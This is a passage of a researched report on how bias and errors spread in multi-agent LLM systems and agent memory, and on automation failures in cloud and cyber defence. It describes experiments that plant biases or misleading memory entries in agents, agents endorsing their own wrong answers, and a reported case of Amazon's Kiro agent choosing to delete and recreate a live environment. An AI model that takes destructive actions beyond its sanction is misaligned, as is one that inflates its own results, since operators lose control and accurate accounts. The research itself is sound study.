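The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated a preference is, not whether it is wrong, whom it favours or whether it harms anyone. If the first agent gives one person 0.6 and the last agent gives a different person 0.6, with the remainder split evenly each time, the total factor is exactly 1 even though the decision has reversed. If a chain's preference for a correct answer grows stronger, the factor rises just as it would for a growing prejudice.

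Several of the printed examples show this problem. In the transplant scenario, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favour the youngest because he is likely to live longest with the kidney. Whether or not that rule is fair, it is a medical argument, and the metric counts it as bias. In the job scenario, one candidate has "100 years of experience" and another is the only one with a record of launching a diversity programme, so the candidates differ in more than age, gender and race. In the account scenario, the agents increasingly "prioritise" a 100-year-old woman, but it is unclear whether that means she should be the first to receive leniency or the first to be suspended.

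The metric can also show an improvement where there was none. In a scenario about whom to meet for a date, the first three agents preferred the youngest person. The fourth answered 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, which gives a Gini close to zero, but this was because it answered a different question. The reason it gave was about an insurance claim for water damage.

The set-up pushes the agents towards strong preferences because the prompts require a comparison and tell them to consider age, race and gender, which a well-designed system would avoid. The tables give averages over 70 scenarios without margins of error, and the eight models in them date from 2024 and early 2025. Li and colleagues examined the direction of the preferences in one case, a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents. Across all the scenarios, the chain tended to favour younger people, women and Black people, so its preferences were not just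 random. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. When agents must choose between people and read one another's reasons, their preferences usually become more extreme. The experiment does not show whether a working system discriminates more at its end than at its start, which would require cases with known right answers.

### Planting a bias in one agent

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to answering that question. Agents predicted which students would fail an exam, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. The researchers secretly instructed some agents to favour either women or men in borderline cases, then compared the results with a run without those instructions.

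Their measure, Favor Bias Strength, adds the fall in predicted failures for the favoured group to the rise for the other group. If b is a group's predicted failure rate in the clean run and r is its rate in the biased run, then:

FBS = (b − r, for the favoured group) + (r − b, for the other group)

Suppose the clean system predicts that 30% of each group will fail. If the instruction changes this to 20% for women and 35% for men, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A score of zero means the instruction did not change the gap. Because the score compares against the clean run, it does not measure any bias the system already had.

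Wu and colleagues compared three pipelines. In the simplest, one agent made the prediction. The next added an agent that explained patterns in the data to the predictor. The most elaborate also included a conventional statistical model, which was trained on past records and was not given the instruction. If the agent and the statistical model agreed on pass or fail, the system used the statistical model's estimate. If they disagreed, a judge agent decided.

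When the single predictor was instructed to favour women in mathematics, its score averaged 0.25 across five models from 2025 and 2026, ranging from 0.09 for GPT-5.4 to 0.39 for Gemini 3. Adding an unbiased explaining agent lowered the score for three models and raised it for two. Adding the statistical model and the judge had a much larger effect, cutting the average by 74%, from 0.21 to 0.05, while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

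The protection weakened when all the LLM agents, including the judge, had the instruction. The average was then 0.16, and Gemini 3 reached 0.37. Wu and colleagues conclude that the joint effect of agents' biases exceeds the sum of their separate effects. This was true of Gemini 3, whose separate effects add up to only 0.19, but on the mathematics data it held for just two of the five models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate effects add up to 0.18 and the joint effect was 0.09. On the Portuguese data, the conclusion held for three models, by margins of 0.06 or less, which are small given the uncertainty in each estimate.

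A system can therefore reduce one agent's bias by comparing the agent's output with something the bias has not affected. The earlier evidence on factual errors suggested the same. However, a statistical model trained on past records can carry the biases in those records, and this experiment could not have detected them.

### A stubborn minority

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, planted a bias by fixing the opinions of some agents in a debate. Fifty agents running on Llama 3.2, a small model by Meta, debated four political topics for ten rounds. Each held an opinion from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and read everyone else's opinions and arguments. Most started between −1 and +1 and could move by one step per round, while up to ten stayed at +2 throughout. The researchers ran each set-up 15 times and measured how far the other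 agents moved on average.

| Fixed agents (of 50) | AI regulation | Vaccine mandates | Immigration limits | Climate action | Numerical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

With ten fixed agents, a fifth of the group, the other agents moved almost all the way to the extreme on three topics. Most of this movement happened in the first three rounds.

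In the top row, where no agent held a fixed view, the agents still drifted by 0.66 to 0.78 points on three of the four topics. Berjawi and colleagues attribute this to a leaning in the model itself. The minority's own effect is the difference from that row. With ten fixed agents, the difference is 1.1 to 1.5 points. With two, it is 0.2 to 0.4 points on three topics, and on climate the group moved less than it did with none. The fixed agents always argued for the side the model already favoured, so the experiment didn't test whether they could pull the group the other way. The researchers describe this as the natural next test.

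They also report that the LLM agents moved further than a standard numerical model of opinion predicts (last column). In that model, each ordinary agent gives its original opinion half the weight in every round. The LLM agents had no such anchor, so part of the difference comes from the researchers' choice of settings. A more useful finding for auditors is that the ordinary agents adopted the minority's wording more fully than its position, so a person who read only their messages would have overestimated how much they agreed with the minority.

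### Why bias sometimes shrinks

Agents' readiness to conform and the randomness of their answers help explain why results vary so much. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrowed a model that physicists use for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Agents choose between two options, and m is the group's average choice, from −1 to +1. Leaving out chance variation, the model for identical agents is roughly:

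m(t+1) = tanh[(c × m(t) + h) / T]

Here c is the total pull of the other agents, h is each agent's own leaning and T is the sampling temperature (higher values make an LLM's answers more random). The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. A small leaning grows into near-unanimity when c/T exceeds about 1.

For example, suppose c is 1, h is 0.05 and the group starts evenly split. At a temperature of 0.5, m is 0.10 in the first round, then rises to 0.29, 0.59, 0.86 and 0.95 over the next four. At a temperature of 1.5, it levels off at about 0.10. The agents' leaning is the same in both cases, so testing one agent alone would not show which group will lock in.

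Okawa's experiments broadly followed this pattern. In one, agents built share portfolios and gradually concentrated on American companies. In another, they compared answers written by two models and came to prefer those from their own model. At low temperatures, the groups settled on a biased consensus within a round or two, but this happened much less at higher temperatures. An operator who sets the temperature low to get repeatable answers may therefore make a biased consensus more likely. Raising the temperature has its own risk for an agent that issues commands to a power grid, because unpredictable commands are also hazardous.

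Mixing different models also weakened the consensus. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek) with mixed groups, while artificially biasing the agents towards one of two options. The final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. The choice had no right answer, which makes the effect easy to see but provides little evidence about real decisions.

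Li and colleagues found less benefit from mixing models. After four rounds of their fully connected layout, the total factor was 2.04 for GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 for a mixture of the two. The mixture was somewhat better than the midpoint of the two models but worse than DeepSeek-R1 alone. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Berjawi and colleagues mixed models within a run, so their experiments can't test whether mixing helps.

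Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested only mixed groups, building 20 systems of three different models each to predict people's incomes or credit risk. They measured the gap between accuracy for men and accuracy for women. The median system's gap was 3% smaller than its members' for income and 8% smaller for credit risk. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit risk. In one group, three models with gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points produced a joint gap of more than 13 points. In another, the gap after debate was as low as 7.7 points, although no member's was below 9.5.

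Some of this scatter is probably noise. The income test used 488 people, and if the groups were equal in size, chance would typically move such a gap by three or four points. Comparing systems on the same people removes only part of that error. The largest percentage increases also tend to occur where the original gap was tiny. Even so, the results give no basis for predicting a group's bias from its members' biases, and Madigan and colleagues conclude that each system needs testing as a whole.

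Mixing models is therefore reasonable to try, but it does not replace measurement. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) similarly declines to recommend mixing suppliers as an established way to reduce bias.

### A test an operator can run

None of these experiments took place in a control room or dispatch centre, and their results vary too much between models and layouts for an operator to apply the figures to its own system. An ambulance service, for example, might suspect that its agents rank village calls below equally urgent city calls. One agent takes the call and writes notes, a triage agent sets the priority, and a third assigns the ambulance.

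The operator starts with matched cases, which are pairs that differ in one attribute. It writes 400 emergency calls in two versions each, identical except that one comes from a village and the other from the city. The change must not affect the right answer. The operator can therefore vary location when testing priority, which should depend on the patient's condition, but not when testing predicted arrival times, which really do differ between village and city. Varying several attributes at once, as Li and colleagues did with age, gender and race, makes it hard to tell which one mattered. Types of event are harder to match, because turning heatstroke into a road accident takes more than changing one word, so the operator needs clinicians to pair cases of equal urgency.

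*When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) describes a protocol of matched cases that extends this method to debates between agents. If the agents choose from a list, the operator should also shuffle the options, as Bosnjakovic did, so that a preference for the first item does not look like a preference for a group.

The next step is to compare each group's error rates at the start and end of the chain. Urgent calls given too low a priority need to be counted separately from minor calls given too high a priority. Otherwise, overall accuracy could be the same for villages and the city even if the errors in villages were missed emergencies and those in the city were needless ambulances.

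Suppose all 400 calls are urgent. At the entry, judging by the first agent's notes, there are 20 pairs in which only the village version ranks too low and 12 in which only the city version does. Pairs in which both versions succeed or both fail cancel out, so the gap is 8 in 400, or 2 points. At the exit, the counts are 36 and 12, and the gap is 6 points. A rough 95% margin of error is twice the square root of the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

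- Entry: 2 × √32 / 400, or about 2.8 points
- Exit: 2 × √48 / 400, or about 3.5 points

The exit gap is clearly above zero, but the entry gap might be zero. The amplification factor of 3 is therefore unreliable, because dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result. The operator should report the 4-point increase alongside the factor, with a margin of error calculated from how each pair changed between entry and exit.

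Repeated runs are necessary because an LLM agent may rank the same call differently each time. The operator could run every version five times and use the most common result. It should also compare two batches of runs of the same version, because any difference between them is noise. Five runs of 400 pairs are not equivalent to 2,000 independent pairs. Bosnjakovic warns that repeated answers from one model partly measure the same behaviour again, which makes statistical tests look more certain than they are. Extra runs make the result for each call more stable, but the operator needs more calls to test whether the result holds for calls in general.

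To distinguish accumulation from amplification, the operator also gives the triage agent the same calls with and without the first agent's notes. If the gap between villages and the city is the same both times, the triage agent has its own bias, and the chain is accumulating it. If the gap is wider with the notes, something in the notes is amplifying it. The operator can then remove the caller's district from the notes, or have the triage agent rank each call before reading the notes, and run the 400 pairs again.

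## When an agent's past actions shape its next data

The test with 400 pairs of calls measures bias in a single pass through a chain of agents. An agent could pass it in January and be biased by June because its own decisions have changed the records it relies on. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the loop for a single agent. The agent's decisions determine what it writes to memory, and those memories shape its later decisions.

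A feedback loop can form in three ways. An agent may send help to places where earlier teams found need, so its records increasingly cover those places. It may write reports that other agents, or later versions of its own model, treat as fact. Or it may keep a memory of its past decisions and copy them.

### Two districts with equal need

Suppose an agent sends a team each day to look for people in danger from a heatwave. Two districts have equal need, but the record lists 60 past cases in the east and 40 in the west, perhaps because an earlier team was based in the east. The team finds cases only where it goes, and a visit is equally likely to find one in either district.

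If the agent picks a district at random in proportion to the record, 60% of visits go east and produce, on average, 60% of the new cases, so the east's expected share stays at 60% and never corrects. If the agent always picks the top-ranked district, every new case comes from the east. The table shows the expected record (east–west) under both rules and under a third that divides the visits equally.

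| New cases found | In proportion to the record | Always the top-ranked district | Half the visits to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60–40 (60% east) | 60–40 (60% east) | 60–40 (60% east) |
| 100 | 120–80 (60%) | 160–40 (80%) | 110–90 (55%) |
| 900 | 600–400 (60%) | 960–40 (96%) | 510–490 (51%) |

The error comes from comparing districts that the team did not search equally. An audit of individual entries would not catch it because every case in the record is genuine.

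The 60% in the second column is an average over many possible histories. In any one history, where the share settles depends on early luck. From a start of 60 to 40, it settles between 50% and 70% about 95% of the time. From a start of 6 to 4, the west has about a one in four chance of ending up ahead.

### The origin in predictive policing

This analysis comes from research on software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and the officer goes to the district of that colour. The ball is then put back, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When crime rates are equal, this is the proportional rule above, and a district's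 long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls.

Unequal rates make the outcome worse. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the second district, although it has only 52% of the crime. This shift is slow because the gap is so small. If the two districts start level, the urn's equations imply that the record would have to grow about 70-fold before the second district's share reached even 60%.

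The proposed correction discards some of the finds. If 60% of patrols go east, the software keeps each eastern find with probability 40% and each western find with probability 60%. Districts with equal crime rates then add equal numbers of finds to the record, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. This discards 52% of the finds, or 82% if patrols are split 90 to 10. Weighting each find by the inverse of the visiting rate would keep all the data, but a single find in a rarely visited district would then change the estimate a lot. Neither method works if the agent always picks the top-ranked district, because it has no finds from the other one.

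Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with police records from Oakland, California, and estimates of local drug use. If patrols were split between the two regions with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of them. When the researchers updated the urn only with crimes that patrols found, that region ended up with all the patrols. When they gave equal weight to crimes that residents reported, the error was much smaller. The paper's formula gives a long-run share of about 60% in that case.

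Independent reports therefore removed most of the error, but Ensign and colleagues assumed in their model that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. They acknowledge that real reporting varies by area, which is one reason allocating disaster relief is difficult.

### Records that later models read as fact

Agents and other AI tools also write records, and developers may train the next model on them. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this with chest X-ray reports. They trained a model on real reports, had it write new ones, and trained the next generation only on those new reports. They repeated this for four generations, starting from the same original model each time so that only the training data changed. Every generation was still given the real X-rays.

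The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for patients with a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. A separate test showed bias amplification from one round to the next, as image generators retrained on their own X-rays produced a growing share of male patients, from 53% at the start to 70% in the fourth generation. Some of the paper's figures conflict. Detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the model reports the condition in 95% of all images. The direction of the change is therefore better supported than its size.

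The language models also became better at predicting their own text and much worse at predicting real clinical text. So a hospital that tested each new model on recent records, which by then would be mostly AI-written, could see test scores improve while the model got worse.

The experiment is an extreme case because no human-written reports enter after the first round. He and colleagues accept that contamination in practice may be more gradual. When half of the training images were real, the male share ended at 52.6%, close to where it began. Training the text models on up to five times as much synthetic text made them worse. Keeping records varied may not keep them unbiased. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a finding that political bias grew over cycles of self-training even when researchers controlled the general loss of quality and variety.

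An agent's stored records can also affect its later behavior without any retraining. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "memory bias" for cases where an agent infers once that a person is, for example, "likely low income" and carries this guess into every later interaction. The agent then treats the guess as fact, and the person cannot have it corrected in an official file because no official file contains it. The book describes this as a risk but does not measure it.

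### An agent's memory of its own decisions

Many agents store past tasks with their answers and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. They tested agents that answered questions about patient records, planned a car's path and identified network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding to memory.

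| What the agent added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed starting examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks checked against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On patient records and driving, the agent did worse when it stored every task than when it stored nothing new. On network attacks, the first three results are too close to separate. In the driving test, the researchers also replaced the stored answers with correct ones and changed nothing else. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored every task, the gap between the corrected and original versions widened over time. This is good evidence that the stored errors caused the decline.

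The last row relies on known right answers, which an operator rarely has when the agent writes to memory. Usually the agent grades itself instead. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its own wrong answers to factual questions, GPT-5.4 endorsed 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

They also modelled how such errors build up. Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong. The agent's error rate is e = e₀ + κp, where e₀ is its error rate with a clean memory and κ measures how much bad memories harm its answers. If the agent endorses a share ℓ of its wrong answers and s of its right ones, p moves towards:

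eℓ / [eℓ + (1 − e)s]

Suppose e₀ is 20%, ℓ is 40% and s is 90%. Without feedback (κ = 0), 10% of trusted memories would be wrong. With κ at 0.38, roughly the value the researchers measured for an agent that writes database queries, p settles at about 13% and the agent's error rate at 25%. The feedback makes the agent worse but doesn't cause runaway errors, although a much larger κ could. A flawed memory can still help, since in the database test the agent with self-graded memory did slightly better than one with no memory (54.0% against 52.4%).

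Some agents store general rules as well as past cases. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a wrong rule affects the agent's actions, and that the agent may later derive the same rule again from the record of those actions. They compared agents that kept their rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. Discarding the guidance raised success on simulated household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% with the model Llama-4-Scout, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% with the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next. They also traced rules to their predecessors and found that, in most settings, rules with a harmful predecessor were more often harmful themselves. However, they could not separate inheritance from other causes, such as harder tasks.

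Biased feedback from users can strengthen the loop. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that already contained misleading entries, then stored each answer for the agent to read in the next round. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about safe but less convenient answers, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe responses in tasks with software tools rose from 73.5% to 94.0% over three rounds. Without that feedback, the rate rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The high starting rates reflect the planted entries and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

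A bias can persist after its source is removed. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulated hiring panel in which researchers instructed one agent to apply ethnic stereotypes for two rounds. The bias spread to the rest of the panel and continued after the researchers withdrew the instruction.

### Evidence from deployed agents

None of these studies documents a feedback loop in an LLM agent deployed in infrastructure or emergency services. They used benchmarks and simulations, including simulated patrols in the policing study. The closest case is a small loop in AI Village that lasted only days, in which agents took an empty file as proof that a contact list existed.

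The lack of a documented feedback loop is weak evidence of safety. To notice one, someone would have to measure need separately from the agent's records, and an operator who trusts those records has little reason to do so. The EU's AI Act has a provision on feedback loops, so some operators may have to look for them anyway.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for the two districts is exploratory sampling, in which some teams go to places the agent would not choose. Those teams are then unavailable to help elsewhere. If visits find a case 10% of the time, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 visits per district (2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.03). A service that can spare two random visits a day would need 400 days to cover both districts. That is acceptable for routine inspections but too slow for a flood that lasts a week, so the sampling has to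 happen between crises or use a method that takes less staff time, such as phone surveys.

Marking agent-written records lets developers limit how many enter a training set. He and colleagues call for permanent tags in health records and a minimum share of human-written data in retraining. The tag has to survive copying and editing, and someone must decide how to label a report that an agent drafted and a doctor corrected. A minimum share also limits the size of the training set. With 10,000 human-written reports and a 50% minimum, the set cannot exceed 20,000 reports. For agents with memory, the tag could include the rules the agent was using when it wrote the record. If a rule turns out to be wrong, deleting it would leave the records it influenced in place, but the tags would let the operator find them.

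Agents' memory entries can also be deleted. Xiong and colleagues removed entries that had led to poor results. This raised accuracy on patient records from 38.9% to 42.7% when they judged results against the right answers, but lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% when an LLM was the judge. Deleting rarely used entries saved a lot of storage with little loss of accuracy, but in an emergency service those entries may be the ones about floods and blackouts.

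Letting old cases expire can even worsen the first kind of loop. Suppose the heatwave record holds only 100 cases, each new case replaces an old one at random, and the agent allocates visits in proportion to each district's share of the record. Chance alone will eventually remove one district from the record, and the agent would then never visit that district again. There is a 60% chance that it will be the west.

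Independent measurement addresses all three routes because it supplies data that the agent's decisions have not shaped. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for grading agents on signals recorded in external systems rather than on their own accounts of what they did. Asadolahi and colleagues tested a similar idea by using different checkers to correct the scores an agent had given its memories. Checking against retrieved outside evidence raised the correlation between the scores and the truth from 0.22 to 0.81, while the best LLM judge without such evidence raised it only to 0.32. When three such judges all agreed, they were right 21% of the time.

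The heatwave teams could use hospital admissions for heatstroke, counted by home address, as an outside measure. Hospitals already collect these data, so the count costs little, but it misses people who never reached a hospital. If the west has fewer ambulances because the agent sends them east, admissions will be biased in the same way as the agent's own record. A door-to-door survey of randomly chosen homes would avoid this bias but cost much more.

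## Agents in cyber defence and cloud operations

A defensive agent monitors an organisation's computers for signs of an attack and carries out some or all of the response. It analyses events such as logins, file transfers and program launches. A large organisation can record millions of these a day, far more than its staff could read, and an intruder may do serious damage within minutes. These are good reasons to automate, but the agent then has to judge which events are normal, and it may have the power to shut systems down.

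### From alert to response

Suppose a railway company's software raises an alert at 3 a.m. because an account has copied a large amount of data from the server behind the ticket machines. The cause could be a thief or a new backup job. An agent would handle the alert in four steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What a wrong decision can do |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Ranks the alert or dismisses it | Leave a thief at work, or waste an investigator's time |
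| Investigation | Gathers logs and works out what happened | Give the next step a false account |
| Isolation | Cuts the server off from the network, or locks the account | Stop the ticket machines |
| Patching | Changes software or settings to close the weakness | Break every machine that receives the change |

Triage and investigation only produce information, so a mistake there does not cause an outage until someone acts on it. Isolating a machine takes effect at once. If the agent isolates an office laptop, one person loses some working time, but if it isolates a login server, it locks out everyone who depends on that server, as an attacker might.

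A bad patch can cause an even wider outage. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies' sites, had such an outage on 5 December 2025, although its engineers caused it rather than an agent. They were protecting customers against a newly disclosed weakness in widely used web software, and they released the main change gradually. They then switched off an internal testing tool that did not support that change, using a system that updates every server within seconds. This exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The second change took full effect within a minute, two minutes before the company declared an incident, so a supervisor could not have stopped it halfway. An agent that installs patches would need to release minor side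 changes as gradually as the patch itself.

### Ten attacks in a million events

Suppose an agent checks a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. It detects 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.9 of the ten malicious events and raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of 999,990), so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

This is the base-rate problem. If π is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

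dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

Because π is only 0.00001 here, even a small f can make most alarms false. Raising d to 100% would catch one more attack every ten days but would not reduce the false alarms. Reducing f to 0.001% would cut the false alarms to ten a day, and about half of all alarms would then be real. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since an agent that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.999% of events.

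Whether automatic isolation is worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks do. If each false alarm takes a different machine offline for half an hour, the company loses 500 machine-hours a day. Stopping each real attack would then have to save more than 50 machine-hours. More generally, stopping an attack must prevent about 100 times as much harm as a wrongful isolation causes. Office laptops may meet this threshold, because ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) can spread from one laptop to a whole company. A login server probably doesn't, because wrongly isolating it once could do more harm than most of the attacks.

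If people checked all 1,010 alarms at five minutes each, it would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven analysts. An agent that only did triage could save most of that time, but it might dismiss real attacks. If it wrongly dismissed 5% of them, the company would miss an extra attack every two days.

Shared errors limit what a second check can do here too. If two independent detectors with the same error rates had to flag an event before isolation, false alarms would fall to about one a day, and the pair would still catch 98% of attacks. But a backup job moved to 3 a.m. will look odd to any detector that reads the same logs. If 40 of the 1,000 false alarms are of this kind, about four false alarms remain for every real attack. Further reviews of the same logs won't remove them, but a phone call to the person who runs the backups would.

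### Who counts as unusual

Many detectors learn what is normal from past activity and flag whatever departs from it. Because the majority's habits define what is normal, legitimate users with different habits cause more false alarms.

Suppose 1% of the million events come from a depot whose staff work at night over a satellite link. The detector wrongly flags 3% of the depot's events, or 300 a day. If the company still has 1,000 false alarms in total, the other events account for 700, a rate of 0.07%. The depot's rate is more than 40 times as high, yet the overall rate is still 0.1%. With automatic isolation, the depot would keep losing its connection while head office noticed almost nothing. To find the problem, the company would have to compare false-alarm rates by site, shift and type of connection. It might also find demographic bias, for example if most of its night staff are migrants.

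The bias can sustain itself through the kind of feedback loop described in the previous section. Each isolation removes some of the depot's activity from the records the detector learns from, so the depot continues to look unusual. A separate definition of normal for the depot would help, but it would be based on a hundredth of the data, and it would treat any intruder who was already there when the records began as normal.

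An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 shows how automatic decisions can shut out legitimate users, though it did not arise from a biased definition of normal. A fault gave all traffic through Cloudflare's older software a bot score of zero. Cloudflare (2025) acknowledges that customers with rules to block bots would have seen many false positives, meaning they turned away real visitors.

The other case occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. For almost three hours during its October outage, customers could not create or view support cases, their usual way of reporting problems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a subsystem that supplies account information. The support site was designed to handle that subsystem not responding, but the subsystem returned invalid responses instead, so the site blocked legitimate users.

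### When ordinary automation fails in combination

The AWS outage began on the night of 19 October in the automation that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program writes plans for directing traffic, and three independent copies of another program apply them. One copy checked before it started that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it ran unusually late and did not check again before overwriting a new plan with its old one. Another copy then deleted that old plan, which was now in use, during a routine clean-up. This left DynamoDB without an address, and the automation could not repair the record.

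Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and became overloaded as it tried to reconnect. The engineers had no established procedure for recovering from the overload, so they had to proceed carefully.

A third problem then arose in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The checks sometimes failed healthy equipment, withdrew it from service and returned it when it passed the next test. This repeated switching overloaded the health checks, which then withdrew more capacity. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic withdrawals, and the affected load balancers recovered.

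A defensive agent that isolates healthy machines would do much the same thing. AWS's remedy was to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and a similar limit would suit an agent. If the railway company's agent could isolate only 20 machines a day without approval, the company would lose at most 10 machine-hours to false alarms instead of 500. The limit would also slow the agent's response to a real attack spreading through hundreds of machines, so someone would have to be available to raise the limit.

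*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two October outages in a Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' applications. The service's safeguards released each new configuration in stages and checked the servers' health at every stage. On 9 October, the safeguards blocked a faulty configuration, but engineers bypassed them during a manual clean-up. On 29 October, another faulty configuration passed every check because the servers crashed only later, in a delayed step. By then the system had saved the faulty version as its "last known good" copy, which it uses for recovery.

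A quick test after an agent isolates a server or installs a patch could miss delayed harm in the same way. Microsoft has since made its servers finish processing a configuration before the next stage begins. It also slowed global release from 5–10 minutes to about 45, at least until it had further safeguards in place. Customers' changes to their firewall rules go through the same release process, so the slowdown also delayed protection against new attacks for a time.

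Cloudflare's November outage was hard to diagnose. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used by the bot detector, and the software that handles web traffic failed because the file was too large. The system produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing. Most traffic did not flow normally again for about three hours. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down. Staff first suspected a very large attack. A defensive agent with the same evidence could have made the same mistake and blocked traffic or isolated servers that were already failing.

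Joe Vaccaro, a vice-president at the network equipment company Cisco, describes these failures as cases in which every system worked correctly. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), he predicts that AI agents will make them more common. In his main example, which is invented, one agent adds database capacity, another removes it to save money, and a third redirects traffic. Within two minutes the database is down. The mechanism is plausible because an agent cannot easily tell whether another agent's action was deliberate or a mistake.

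In their own accounts of the 2025 outages, AWS and Microsoft both reported defects in their software, and Microsoft's engineers had overridden a working safeguard. The defects had done no comparable harm until an unusual sequence of events exposed them, so testing each part separately had not been enough. None of the companies' accounts attributes an outage to an LLM agent.

### Agents with permission to delete

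The best-known cloud outage linked to an AI agent was small, and its cause is disputed. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in mainland China. Four people told the *Financial Times* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. They said Kiro then chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* covers both these claims and the company's reply.

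Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames a user's error, a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and says the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

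Critics found this unconvincing. Corey Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that "one of 39 regions" plays down the failure of a service across a whole separate division of AWS's cloud. He also accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI products. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that review of their changes became mandatory only after the incident.

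The two explanations are compatible. The misconfigured role let Kiro delete the environment, and if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete it. Amazon's comparison with other tools applies only to the permissions, because a conventional script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that instruction into it. Without the agent's logs, an outsider cannot tell how much of the plan came from the engineers. One senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

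AI advice can also contribute to an outage when a person carries out the action. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed another *Financial Times* report, which linked AI tools to four serious incidents on Amazon's retail site in one week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out. According to Quinn, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from outdated internal documents. This resembles the outdated notice that spread through agent teams in Xie and colleagues' experiment, except that here a person took the final step.

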